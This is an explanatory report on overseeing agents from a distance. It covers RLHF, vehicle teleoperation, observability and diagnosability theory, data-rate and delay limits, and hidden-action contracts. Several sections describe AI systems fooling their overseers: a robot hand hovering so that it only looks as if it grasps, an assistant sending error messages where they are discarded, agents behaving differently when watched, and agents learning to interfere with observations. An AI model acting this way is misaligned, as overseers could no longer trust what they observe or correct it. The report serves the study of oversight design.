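# Overseeing an agent from a distance: monitoring through cameras and communication links, and what stays hidden

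## What it means to oversee an agent from a distance

Remote oversight means supervising a machine, a program or a person from another place, through cameras, sensor readings, logs or messages. Companies oversee driverless cars, delivery robots, software agents and employees this way. The supervisor has to decide whether to reward, correct or stop the work based on the information received, and good and bad work can look alike in it.

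One example from 2017 is a simulated robot hand trained to grasp an object. People watched short video clips of its attempts from a single camera angle and picked the better ones, and a learning program shifted the hand's movements toward whatever they picked. The hand ended up hovering between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to hold it. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post in which OpenAI announced the training method, describes the case and how the researchers fixed it, by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth. Hovering in the right spot is presumably easier to stumble upon than a real grasp, and it earned the same approval, so the program need not have intended a trick.

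The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, which in the example is the researchers. The *overseer* watches the agent for the principal. The evaluators did this in the example, but often the principal does it alone, and sometimes a program does. The *agent* is the machine, program or person that acts, here the program that moved the hand. The *state* is everything about the agent and its surroundings that matters to the outcome, seen or not, such as whether the fingers touch the object. An *observation* is any information about the state that reaches the overseer, such as a video clip, a log entry or a message. The *channel* is the link that carries observations to the overseer and instructions back. It has limited capacity and some delay, or *latency*, which means the one-way delay unless stated otherwise. An *intervention* is any act by which the overseer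 changes what the agent does. The evaluators could intervene only weakly, by choosing between two clips, and their choice affected only what the hand did later.

*Partial observability* is the condition in which different states can produce the same observation. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents it with a function $O$ that turns each state into an observation. Suppose $s$ is a real grasp, $s'$ is a hover in front of the camera, and $O(s) = O(s')$. Any rule that scores the hand using only the image must then give both states the same score, however conscientious the evaluators are. The white lines helped because they changed $O$ so that the two states produced different images.

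### Training on human judgements

The method that produced the hovering hand is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to favour the actions that earned more of it. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the 2017 paper that sets out the method, Christiano, Leike and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Their solution was to have people compare pieces of behaviour and let a second program work out the reward from the comparisons.

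Three processes run side by side. The agent acts in its environment and learns from a predicted reward. Meanwhile the system selects pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person marks which of the two is better, or that they are equally good, or that no comparison is possible. A *reward model*, a learned program that scores behaviour and stands in for the human judge during training, then adjusts its scores to fit all the choices made so far, and the agent goes on learning from the new scores. The fitting rests on an assumption about how people choose. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

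$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Equal totals give an even chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

The reward model is meant to reduce how much behaviour a person has to judge. OpenAI reports that a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, while the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. Nine hundred pairs of such clips come to between half an hour and an hour of footage, so the evaluator saw roughly one per cent of what the robot did, and the reward model judged the rest.

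The reward model scored the rest of the agent's behaviour as the evaluator would have, with the same blind spots. In the published design, it receives the agent's observations and actions, which may well contain enough information to distinguish grasping an object from merely hovering near it. But nothing in the training would push the model to use that information, because it learned to predict the choices of people who could not tell the two apart. Companies have since used RLHF to train ChatGPT, Claude and other language models, usually by having people compare two written answers. The original problem persists in robotics. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that robots that learn from camera-based reward models still pick up behaviour that only looks like success.

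### What an overseer can do, and what each act asks of the channel

Choosing between clips after the fact is slow and indirect, and most overseers can do more. Engineers of road vehicles have thought hardest about how to classify what an overseer can do. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) reviewed the competing vocabularies and found the same name used for different tasks, and several names used for the same task. Five acts are enough for this report: watching, advising, approving, taking over and shutting down.

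Watching changes nothing by itself, but Shi and colleagues treat it as a precondition for the rest of oversight. It needs only a one-way channel with enough capacity to carry the details that matter. Delay is harmless if the overseer will use the observations next week to set a bonus or retrain a model, but it becomes a problem if the overseer wants to act on what is happening now. For AI systems, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists watching during use alongside audits before a system's release and investigations after an incident, both of which work more slowly.

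Advising means supplying information while the agent keeps control. On the road, this is called *remote assistance*. In the standard definition, from the engineering body SAE International, a distant person gives information or advice when a driverless vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The reply may be a single word, so the harder part is giving the person a good enough picture of the situation to answer. Some delay is tolerable if the vehicle can wait safely and the answer is still true when it arrives, but an answer such as "the lane is clear" can soon become false.

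When an overseer's role is to approve, the agent proposes a step and waits for permission before acting. A channel that is slow, or even fails for a while, then delays the work. However good the link, something has to recognise which steps need permission, and the overseer never hears about a step that passes as routine. The vehicle literature does not classify approval consistently. Authorising a manoeuvre that the vehicle has suggested usually counts as assistance, but one of the schemes that Shi and colleagues review puts releasing a stopped vehicle into a separate class of "remote intervention", along with ordering a safe stop and switching the system off.

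Taking over places the greatest demands on the link. In *remote driving*, a distant person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time, so the link must carry current video to the driver and commands to the car without interruption. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about four metres in 300 milliseconds. If the video is delayed by that long, the driver sees the car about four metres behind its true position, and the car moves further while the command travels back.

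A shutdown command needs only one bit, but that bit has to arrive, and the vehicle has to stop somewhere safe. A car on a railway crossing, for example, has to clear the crossing first. Designers therefore give automated vehicles a *minimal risk condition*, a safe stopped state that the vehicle tries to reach when it cannot continue or loses its link. Losing the link then triggers a stop, so the vehicle can stop without receiving a command.

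Software agents have a similar range. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant may have no way to take control, but can pause the agent, comment and ask for changes. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of agents that companies build for themselves, adopts these roles. Under this scheme, the agent contacts an approver only in specified risky situations, and an observer can only monitor. Feng and colleagues argue that the choice among these roles is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, so a very capable agent can still be required to ask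 before every step. An overseer has only the interventions that somebody built in beforehand, so an observer with no stop button can do little about a mistake, even when it is fully visible.

### Five ways in which behaviour stays hidden

Whatever powers overseers have, they decide whether to use them based on what they observe. An agent's behaviour can fail to inform the overseer's judgement in five ways.

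1. The sensor does not capture it. Lang and colleagues describe a software assistant that installs graphics drivers and can redirect error messages to a place where the operating system discards them. The user then reads a log without errors, which fits a computer that the assistant left untouched and equally fits a failed installation.

2. The link drops or delays it. Radio signals take about 1.3 seconds to travel between the Moon and the Earth. An operator on the ground who steers a machine on the Moon therefore sees the effect of each command more than two and a half seconds after sending it, and anything that goes wrong in between stays out of view until it is too late to prevent.

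3. The overseer receives it but does not look, or misreads it. In January 2026 a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. The case comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board. There was no crash.

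4. It leaves no outward trace. What an agent knows or intends is of this kind. A false statement from a language model reads the same whether the model lacked the right answer or had it and gave another. Lang and colleagues counted the problem of drawing out such knowledge as unsolved in 2024.

5. It would occur only when nobody watches. A driver who slows down for a speed camera and accelerates behind it produces a spotless record. Every measurement in that record is correct, and the error lies in taking the watched stretch of road as a sample of the rest.

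The distinctions matter mostly because the remedies differ. A second camera helps with the first problem, and a faster link helps with the second. More time, better training or a second observer may help with the third. A sharper picture of the same scene does little to reveal an agent's knowledge and intentions, or conduct that depends on being watched.

Some real cases are hard to classify. The robot hand looks like a sensor failure, but OpenAI wrote that the white lines made depth easy to estimate, so the original clips may have held faint cues that the evaluators missed. The school bus case looks more like human error, but that is also uncertain. NTSB was still working on the probable cause when it published its account, and the wrong "No" could have come from a hasty look at a clear picture or a careful look at a poor one. Waymo should work on its staff if the look was hasty and on its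 cameras if the picture was poor.

### Supervisory control and hidden action

Two research traditions had worked on these problems long before anyone trained a robot hand on human preferences. One grew out of machines that people operate from afar. In the 1940s, engineers at Argonne National Laboratory built mechanical arms that let an operator outside a sealed cell handle radioactive material inside it. Closed-circuit television later let the operator work from any distance. *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan's survey of research needs for space work, recounts this history and its problems. Operators lost track of where the remote arm was. Video gave them poor depth perception, and Sheridan suggests several camera views at once or computer-generated images as remedies, some thirty years before the white lines. Delay forced operators to make a small move, wait for the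 picture, and move again.

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was a central figure in *supervisory control*, the response to the delay problem. A person sends goals, constraints and plans to a computer at the remote site, which follows them using its own sensors and reports back on progress and difficulties. The computer makes fast corrections on site, so they don't have to cross the link. In *Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) had already examined remote underwater work by degree of automation. Its ten-level scale is a precursor to the levels now used for driverless cars and AI agents.

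The other tradition comes from economics, where a *hidden action* is a choice by the agent that the principal cannot observe. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, uses the example of a machine repairman. The owner sees how long the machine runs before it breaks down again. A long run may come from careful work or from luck, so pay based on running time rewards both. Complete monitoring would solve the problem but is generally impossible or too expensive. Holmstrom's analysis, which won him a share of the 2016 Nobel prize in economics, shows that even imperfect information about the action has value. According to Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), the prize committee's summary for general readers, the problem arises only when the two sides' interests conflict and the principal cannot observe everything the agent does. If the agent wanted exactly what the principal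 wanted, a fixed salary would be enough.

Research on supervisory control has mostly dealt with the overseer's limited view, and not with agents that gain from the overseer's mistakes. Sheridan's undersea arm gains nothing when its operator misjudges a distance, but a repairman gains when the owner mistakes luck for effort. A program being trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is in the repairman's position, at least in a mechanical sense, because the training adjusts it to increase the overseer's approval.

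## Mathematical limits on what can be seen and corrected through a link

Distant oversight would be difficult even if agents had nothing to gain from the overseer's mistakes. A bad camera angle can hide a failed grasp, and a warning that arrives too late is useless even if it is honest. Mathematicians and control engineers have worked out the limits these difficulties impose. Most of their theorems assume that the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching, so they leave out some of the worst problems.

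### Histories that look the same

The observation function $O$ applies to whole histories as well as to single states. Over time the agent passes through a history of states, $h = (s_1, s_2, \dots, s_T)$, and the overseer receives the record $O(h) = (O(s_1), O(s_2), \dots, O(s_T))$. Any conclusion the overseer draws from the record is some function $f$ of it. So if two histories $h$ and $h'$ give the same record, they lead to the same conclusion:

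$$O(h) = O(h') \;\Rightarrow\; f(O(h)) = f(O(h'))$$

That line is the whole proof. It doesn't depend on how $f$ works, so it applies to a tired employee and to a program with unlimited computing power. Watching for longer helps only if the two histories eventually produce different observations.

The overseer can still judge which history is more likely. Most sensors err only some of the time, so it is more realistic for $O$ to give probabilities. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines $O$ as the probability of each observation, given the new state and the latest actions of both the human and the machine. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a state after an observation.

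Suppose a robot hand has tried to pick up a ball, and past attempts suggest a probability of 0.6 that it holds the ball. A front camera always shows "held" when the hand holds the ball, and it also shows "held" in half of the cases where the hand does not. The overseer sees "held":

$$P(\text{held} \mid \text{front camera shows "held"}) = \frac{0.6 \times 1}{0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = 0.75$$

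If the overseer asks for more frames and each errs independently, as with random noise in the image, ten frames that all show "held" would raise the probability to 0.999. But if the error comes from the camera angle, because the hand blocks the view of the gap, every frame repeats it. Ten misleading frames are then as likely as one, so the probability stays at 0.75 however many frames arrive. An overseer who wrongly treats these frames as independent will become almost certain but still be wrong a quarter of the time.

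A side camera does much more. Suppose it too always shows a real grasp, and shows "held" falsely only one time in ten, independently of the front camera. If both show "held", the probability is

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.6}{0.62} \approx 0.97$$

Some of that gain depends on the two cameras' errors being independent. If the side camera errs only on hovers where the front camera also errs, both are wrong in a tenth of the failures, and the result drops to about 0.94.

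Whether the side camera is worth buying depends on the decision the overseer has to make. An overseer might let the arm swing over somebody's head only if the probability of a firm hold is at least 0.9. With the front camera alone, that probability is either 0.75 or zero, so the overseer never approves and the camera makes no difference to the decision. With both cameras, the overseer approves 62 attempts in 100, two of them mistakenly.

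### Blackwell's ordering, and why processing cannot restore what was lost

Cameras can sometimes be ranked without asking what each overseer wants to decide. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) treats anything that yields evidence about an unknown state as an "experiment", which includes a camera. One experiment is at least as informative as another if every decision maker, whatever the stakes and prior beliefs, can do at least as well with it. No one could check this for each of the infinitely many possible decisions, but it is equivalent to a condition on the two experiments alone. The worse one must be a *garbling* of the better one, meaning a copy that someone could produce by adding noise. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gives a new proof of the equivalence that also covers experiments with infinitely many possible outcomes.

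In symbols, let $P(x \mid s)$ be the chance that the better camera shows $x$ in state $s$, and $Q(y \mid s)$ the chance that the worse one shows $y$. Then $Q$ is a garbling of $P$ if there is a random rule $g$ such that

$$Q(y \mid s) = \sum_x g(y \mid x)\, P(x \mid s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

The rule $g$ may use only the picture $x$, not the state itself. According to the lecture notes *Informativeness and Blackwell's theorem* (2026), someone with access to the better signal can replicate the worse one.

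The two cameras pass this test. Someone who has only the side camera can imitate the front camera by keeping every "held" report and changing four out of nine "not held" reports to "held". When the hand does not hold the ball, the side camera reports "held" 10% of the time, and the relabelling adds four ninths of the other 90%, for a total of 50%, which is the front camera's error rate. Real grasps are still always reported as "held". Someone who has only the front camera cannot imitate the side camera, because they would have to change some "held" reports to "not held". This would mislabel some real grasps, which the side camera never does.

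Blackwell's order leaves many pairs of sensors unranked. Suppose a touch sensor never fires without a real grasp but misses one grasp in five. Adding noise to the side camera's signal cannot reproduce the touch sensor's, or vice versa. An overseer who mostly fears a dropped ball would prefer the touch sensor, while one who mostly fears stopping good work would prefer the camera. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls Blackwell's order "quite demanding" for this reason and proposes a looser one that can rank more pairs.

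Blackwell's result also limits what software at the overseer's end can do. Sharpening, summarising or scoring an image means applying some rule to the picture after it has arrived, so the output is a garbling of the picture and cannot be more informative than the picture itself. An enhancement program can draw a crisp edge between the fingers and the ball, but if the image had no trace of that edge, the program must have based it on what such scenes usually look like. This limit did not apply to OpenAI's white lines because they were in the scene before the camera recorded it.

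The theorem assumes a decision maker who makes perfect use of every observation. People overlook things, so a program that circles a faint shadow may help them a lot even though it adds no information. Emmons and colleagues construct a case in which a person makes more errors when given the complete information, and so does better with less of it. Image processing can therefore be worth using, provided that the evidence is already in the image.

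### Observability: enforcing a rule on a partial view

An overseer may need less knowledge to enforce a rule than to find out exactly what happened. Control engineers study this with *discrete-event systems*, models in which a machine moves from one condition to another through events such as "grip" or "lift". A supervisor can see some of the events and block some of them, but it cannot make an event happen. *On observability of discrete-event systems* (Lin and Wonham, 1988) shows when such a supervisor can hold the machine to a given set of permitted event sequences.

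There are two main conditions. The rule must be *controllable*, which means that no event the supervisor is unable to block leads from a permitted sequence to a forbidden one. It must also be *observable*. Write $P(s)$ for what remains of a sequence $s$ after deleting the events that the supervisor cannot see. A rule is observable if, for any two permitted sequences $s$ and $s'$ and any event $\sigma$,

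$$P(s) = P(s'),\;\; s\sigma \text{ permitted},\;\; s'\sigma \text{ possible} \;\Rightarrow\; s'\sigma \text{ permitted}$$

If two situations look the same to the supervisor and the same event could come next in both, the rule must either allow that event in both or forbid it in both. Su states the full theorem in *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, a lecture at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. A suitable supervisor exists exactly when the rule meets both conditions and a technical one about which sequences count as finished.

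A small automaton, meaning a diagram of conditions and the events that connect them, makes this concrete:

$$\text{start} \xrightarrow{\text{grip}} A \xrightarrow{\text{lift}} \text{ball lifted} \qquad\qquad \text{start} \xrightarrow{\text{miss}} B \xrightarrow{\text{lift}} \text{empty lift}$$

The rule is that the arm may lift only after a grip. The supervisor can block "lift" but cannot see "grip" or "miss", so it cannot tell condition $A$ from condition $B$. It has to allow lifting in both or block it in both, so it cannot enforce the rule. Blocking every lift would be safe, but the robot would never pick anything up. A sensor that registers "grip" solves the problem.

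Under a different rule, empty lifts are harmless, but after a miss the hand can also clench, which damages the fingers. After a grip it cannot clench because the ball is in the way. The supervisor still cannot tell whether the hand holds the ball, but it can block "clench" at all times without preventing any safe action. Su works through automata of both shapes and remarks that partial observation forces a supervisor to be conservative.

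Su's longer example shows how much the position of a sensor can matter. Two cars in a warehouse travel along the same four tracks in order, and they must never be on Track 1, 2 or 3 together. Sensors register when a car enters Track 1 and when it enters Track 4. One traffic light at Track 1 is enough, because it can keep the second car out until the first reaches Track 4. If the sensors register entry to Track 3 instead of Track 4, no supervisor can meet this requirement, even though there are as many sensor readings as before.

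Su leaves the reason as homework. Suppose Car 1 has entered Track 3 and Car 2 is waiting to follow. Nothing now registers Car 1's departure, so the record is the same whether Track 3 is occupied or free. The supervisor must either let Car 2 in and risk a collision or keep it waiting forever.

Under partial observation, there may also be no best safe rule. For example, a supervisor may be able to lock the door to a robot cell but not see when someone goes through it. It can lock the door and let the robot run, or leave the door unlocked and keep the robot still. Both rules are safe, but a rule that allowed everything either one allows would let the robot start with somebody inside. With full observation, engineers can compute the most permissive safe supervisor. Su shows that with partial observation this may not exist, so somebody has to choose which actions to forbid.

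### Diagnosability: whether a hidden fault must come to light

Sometimes the overseer does need to know what happened, for example to send a mechanic. In the early 1990s, a group at the University of Michigan worked on this with an engineer from Johnson Controls, a maker of heating and ventilation systems. These systems have few sensors, and their valves stick and pumps fail in places that are hard to reach. Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues (1995), in *Diagnosability of discrete-event systems*, defined what makes a hidden fault *diagnosable*. As Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis (2018) summarize it in *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems*, every occurrence of the fault "can be detected with certainty in a bounded number of events".

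Take a heating valve that can stick shut without any direct sign. While it works, each command to open it makes the radiator warm:

$$\text{working: open, warm, open, warm, } \dots \qquad \text{stuck: open, cold, open, cold, } \dots$$

If the overseer receives the temperature readings, the first "cold" after the fault reveals it, so the fault is diagnosable within two events. Without the thermometer, the records with and without the fault are both an endless "open, open, open", so the overseer can never detect the fault from the log. In general, a fault is not diagnosable if some run that continues indefinitely after it has the same record as a faultless run.

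If the radiator instead stays warm for a while after the valve sticks, with no limit on how long, every fault eventually shows but no deadline holds for all of them. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) work through a small system of this kind and distinguish *eventual* from *bounded* diagnosability. An overseer who wants to stop damage needs a short bound. Even a bound on the number of events can allow a long delay if the events come an hour apart or the link delivers them late. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations*, by Wang, Baldi and colleagues, gives separate conditions for late observations.

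Engineers can check for diagnosability before building anything. As Lafortune and colleagues explain, the test runs two copies of the model and searches for a pair of runs with the same visible events, one with the fault and one without. The time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the model. If the system fails the test, adding a sensor is one remedy, but not the only one. Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998), in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, design the controller and the diagnosis together, so that the controller steers the system toward behaviour that reveals faults. A heating controller could, for instance, let the radiator cool now and then to test whether it warms up again.

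The guarantee covers only faults that are in the model. The Michigan group spent much of its effort modeling valves, pumps and controllers, including how each behaves after it fails. This work is laborious for a heating system, and nobody has a comparable list of the ways a software agent that can write and run arbitrary programs can go wrong.

The same mathematics can also be used to hide things. A system is *opaque* if an outsider watching it can never be sure that a secret event has happened, which Lafortune and colleagues describe as a strong form of non-diagnosability. Opacity is useful to a bank guarding against eavesdroppers, but in an agent it would prevent an overseer from confirming that a hidden event had occurred.

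### How many bits a distant controller needs

So far we have assumed that the link carries everything the sensors pick up. A real link has limited capacity, and control theorists have found the exact minimum capacity needed for the basic task of stabilizing an unstable system.

An *unstable* system is one in which small deviations grow, as when somebody balances a broom on a fingertip. In the simplest model, a single number $x$ measures the deviation and changes at each step according to

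$$x_{n+1} = a x_n + z_n - u_n$$

where $z_n$ is a random disturbance, $u_n$ is the correction, and $a$ is the factor by which deviations grow without correction. The controller sits at the far end of the link and learns about $x$ only through $R$ bits per step. Those bits can distinguish $2^R$ cases, so they narrow the range in which $x$ may lie by a factor of $2^R$. The system then widens the range again by a factor of $a$. The controller keeps up only if $2^R > a$, or $R > \log_2 a$.

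Systems with several interacting quantities have several growth factors, the *eigenvalues* $\lambda_i$ of the matrix that describes one step. The *data-rate theorem* is the general result:

$$R > \sum_{|\lambda_i| \geq 1} \log_2 |\lambda_i|$$

Eigenvalues smaller than 1 in magnitude don't add to the required data rate because those deviations die away by themselves. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter proved a version for disturbances of limited size, and *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* (Nair and Evans, 2005) extended it to random disturbances of unlimited size. No coding scheme or control strategy can stabilize the system at a lower rate.

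A system with a single eigenvalue of 4 has a threshold of $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits per step. Suppose the controller initially knows the position to within a range of 1 metre, and disturbances widen that range by 10 centimetres per step. With $M$ possible messages per step, a range $w$ metres wide becomes $4w/M + 0.1$ metres wide after one step.

| Messages per step | Bits per step | Width of the range |
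|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | more than doubles each step, and passes 1 kilometre after ten steps |
| 4 | 2 | grows by 10 cm each step without limit |
| 5 | 2.32 | settles at 50 cm |
| 8 | 3 | settles at 20 cm |

Exactly 2 bits are not enough, because they only cancel the growth while the disturbances accumulate. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that the smallest sufficient number of messages is the whole-number part of $a$, plus one, which is five here. The main difficulty was disturbances with no upper limit, because a single huge shock can push the system outside the range the messages cover. In their scheme, the sender occasionally uses a message just to report whether the system is still inside the expected range. If it is outside, the controller stops correcting and searches ever larger ranges until it finds the system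 again.

A system whose deviations double every second needs slightly more than one bit per second, while a video feed takes millions. The theorem's rate is so low because the sender can work out the one quantity that matters and send only that. A remote driver gets a video feed because nobody can say in advance which details of a street will matter, and a car that could reliably select those details would hardly need the driver.

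Unreliable links are a bigger problem than slow ones. *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) covers links whose capacity fluctuates, sometimes to zero. In a system with an eigenvalue of 4, each lost message multiplies the squared error by 16. If the link loses at least one message in sixteen, the average squared error grows without limit, even if every message that arrives is perfectly precise. A high average capacity cannot make up for the gaps, because the error grows during them.

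### The arithmetic of delay

Delay costs distance as well as information. If a vehicle moves at speed $v$, the picture takes $\tau_1$ to reach the overseer, the decision takes $\tau_d$ and the command takes $\tau_2$ to travel back, then the vehicle covers

$$d = v\,(\tau_1 + \tau_d + \tau_2)$$

before a correction arrives. At 35 miles per hour, or 15.6 metres per second, with 250 milliseconds each way and one second to decide, this is $15.6 \times 1.5$, or about 23 metres. Braking starts only then. At a hard deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, stopping takes another 17 metres or so, which makes about 41 metres in total.

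The link accounts for 8 of the first 23 metres and the person for the other 16 (figures are rounded), so even a perfect link would leave most of that distance. The calculation treats delay only as lost time, although trials have also measured its effects on how well people steer.

Small errors also grow during the wait. A car of average width has about 80 centimetres to spare on either side of a 3.5-metre lane. If it points two degrees off course, it drifts that far sideways in 23 metres and reaches the edge of the lane just as the correction arrives. In the model with an eigenvalue of 4, a deviation grows 64-fold over a delay of three steps. Kostina and colleagues show that a constant delay does not change the minimum number of messages, so the model system remains mathematically stable. But this only requires the deviation to stay finite, which is not enough to keep a car in its lane.

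### Which decisions must stay with the agent

A decision can be left to a distant overseer only if the round trip, including the time to think, is shorter than the time left to prevent harm. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 35 miles per hour, the car reaches them in 1.3 seconds, so a correction that takes 1.5 seconds arrives too late. The car therefore has to handle emergency braking itself. Lane keeping and balance also have to be controlled on board, because errors grow faster than a distant person can correct them, as does the safe stop after a lost link, when no remote command can arrive.

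If an act's safety depends on something only the agent can sense, safe and unsafe situations can look alike to a remote overseer. The overseer can then forbid the act in both, leave the choice to the agent, or add a sensor that tells the two apart.

The overseer can make decisions for the agent when the agent can wait safely. A car stuck behind a parked lorry loses only time while someone decides whether it may cross the centre line. Slowing down also allows more supervision, because at 10 miles per hour the car travels under 7 metres in the same second and a half. In both cases, the agent must still notice when it needs help.

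### When the agent adapts to being watched

All the examples so far assume that the cameras' error rates or the possible faults are known and fixed. This is reasonable for a valve, but an agent that learns from the overseer's reactions can change the error rates.

The front camera falsely showed "held" in half of the failed attempts. That rate depends on where the hand tends to hover as well as on the camera, so it can change even when the camera works exactly as before. Suppose training rewards the hand whenever both cameras show "held", and the hand learns to hover where it appears to hold the ball from both angles. Both cameras then show "held" every time, and the true probability that the hand holds the ball falls back to 0.6, or lower if the hand stops trying to grasp the ball. An overseer who still uses the old error rates believes the probability is 0.97.

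Emmons and colleagues identify what the overseer needs to avoid this. If overseers know the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, their beliefs stay *calibrated*: of all the things they consider 75% likely, 75% are true. This holds even if the agent interferes with the observations, which makes overseers less certain but not systematically wrong. A well-calibrated guess about the policy is also enough, but overseers usually watch an agent because its policy is in doubt.

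Emmons and colleagues also use Blackwell's ordering to define such interference. An action interferes if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given the person a more informative observation. In Blackwell's setting, nobody can adjust how informative the observations are in response to the decision maker. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (2020) states that the classical theorem covers single-player decision problems. Emmons and colleagues note that when several players have conflicting interests, giving everyone more information can leave them all worse off.

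A failed diagnosability test is also more serious when the agent can adapt. The test fails if even one faulty run, however rare, looks the same to the overseer as a faultless one. A valve that sticks at random might almost never produce such a run, so the overseer could reasonably accept the risk. But if training rewards a program for having no detected faults, a program that produces such a run by chance will tend to repeat it.

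## Rewarding an agent for what the overseer can see

Since the 1970s, economists have studied how a principal should pay an agent whose actions the principal can't observe. The agents they study are people who understand the terms and decide how hard to work based on them. Machine-learning theorists later found a similar problem in programs trained on human approval.

### Paying for results when effort is hidden

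Leitner and Wall (2021), in *Micro-level dynamics in hidden action situations with limited information*, set out the sequence of events in Holmstrom's 1979 model. The principal offers a rule for sharing the proceeds, and the agent accepts it and chooses how much effort to make. Luck then combines with that effort to produce the result. The principal sees neither the effort nor the luck, so pay can depend only on the result. The principal does know how effort and luck combine, how likely each kind of luck is, and how much the agent values money and dislikes work.

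Holmstrom works this out for the machine repairman. Effort $a$ sets the average time until the next breakdown, and the owner earns one unit of money for each unit of time $x$ that the machine runs. The repairman values pay of $w$ at $2\sqrt{w}$, so each extra unit of money matters less than the one before, and effort costs the repairman $a^2$. For one particular weighting of the two sides' interests, an owner who could see the effort would pay a flat 0.25 in return for an effort of 1. With hidden effort, the best rule is

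$$s(x) = \left(\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{x}{2}\right)^2$$

The repairman earns 0.06 if the machine breaks down at once, 0.25 if it runs for 0.5, and 1.56 if it runs for 2. Under this rule the repairman puts in an effort of 0.5, so the machine runs half as long on average as it would if the owner could watch. A steeper rule would get more effort, but it would also make pay depend more on luck, which the repairman dislikes and would have to be compensated for.

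The owner can calculate in advance that a rational repairman will choose an effort of 0.5 under this rule. A short run is therefore not evidence of laziness, and the owner cuts the repairman's pay even though he did what the owner expected. The cut is still necessary, because the repairman would have made less effort if a short run didn't put his pay at risk.

If the principal is indifferent to risk, the general rule is

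$$\frac{1}{U'(s(x))} = \lambda + \mu\,\frac{f_a(x,a)}{f(x,a)}$$

Here $U'$ is the value to the agent of a little more money, $f(x,a)$ is the probability density of result $x$ under effort $a$, and $f_a$ is the rate at which that density changes as effort rises. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ depend on the case. The ratio $f_a/f$ measures how strongly a result indicates higher effort. For the repairman it is $(x-a)/a^2$, so a run longer than the average raises pay and a shorter one lowers it.

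### What a further signal is worth

Now suppose the owner receives a second signal $y$. The same formula applies, with $f(x,y,a)$ in place of $f(x,a)$. If the ratio for a given running time varies with $y$ at all, pay should depend on $y$, and both sides can end up better off. Otherwise, tying pay to $y$ only adds luck to the repairman's income, and the owner should ignore it. A signal therefore has value exactly when it carries information about the action beyond what the result reveals, which economists call the *informativeness principle*.

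A second clock that records the running time less accurately is of no use to an owner who has the first one. The outdoor temperature may be useful, even though the repairman has no influence on it. If the machine tends to overheat, a short run is weaker evidence of low effort in a heatwave than in mild weather, and adjusting for this makes the repairman's pay depend less on luck.

*The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014) connects the principle to Blackwell's ordering. Later economists showed that if one set of signals is at least as informative as another in Blackwell's sense, the hidden-action problem costs the principal less under the first set. How much less is hard to calculate in such a general setting, but an owner needs that number to decide whether to buy a sensor. Holmstrom's proof also finds the agent's best effort by setting a derivative to zero, which can give the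 wrong effort in some problems. *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (2018) extends the analysis to such cases.

Harris and Raviv (1979) found an important exception. If the agent doesn't mind risk, watching the action brings no gain. The owner can rent the machine to the repairman for a fixed fee, and the repairman then keeps all the money that extra effort brings in. But someone has to be able to measure what the machine earns, because a rental contract can't pass on a result that nobody observes. In the case of the hovering robot hand, the evaluators couldn't see the action properly or observe the result, so such a contract wouldn't have worked.

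The problem gets worse when the principal knows less. Leitner and Wall simulated principals who had to learn about the environment and the possible actions over time, adjusting the agent's share of the proceeds as they learned. These principals struggled to reach the best rule, which Leitner and Wall call the Sisyphus effect, and some agents put in more effort than was optimal.

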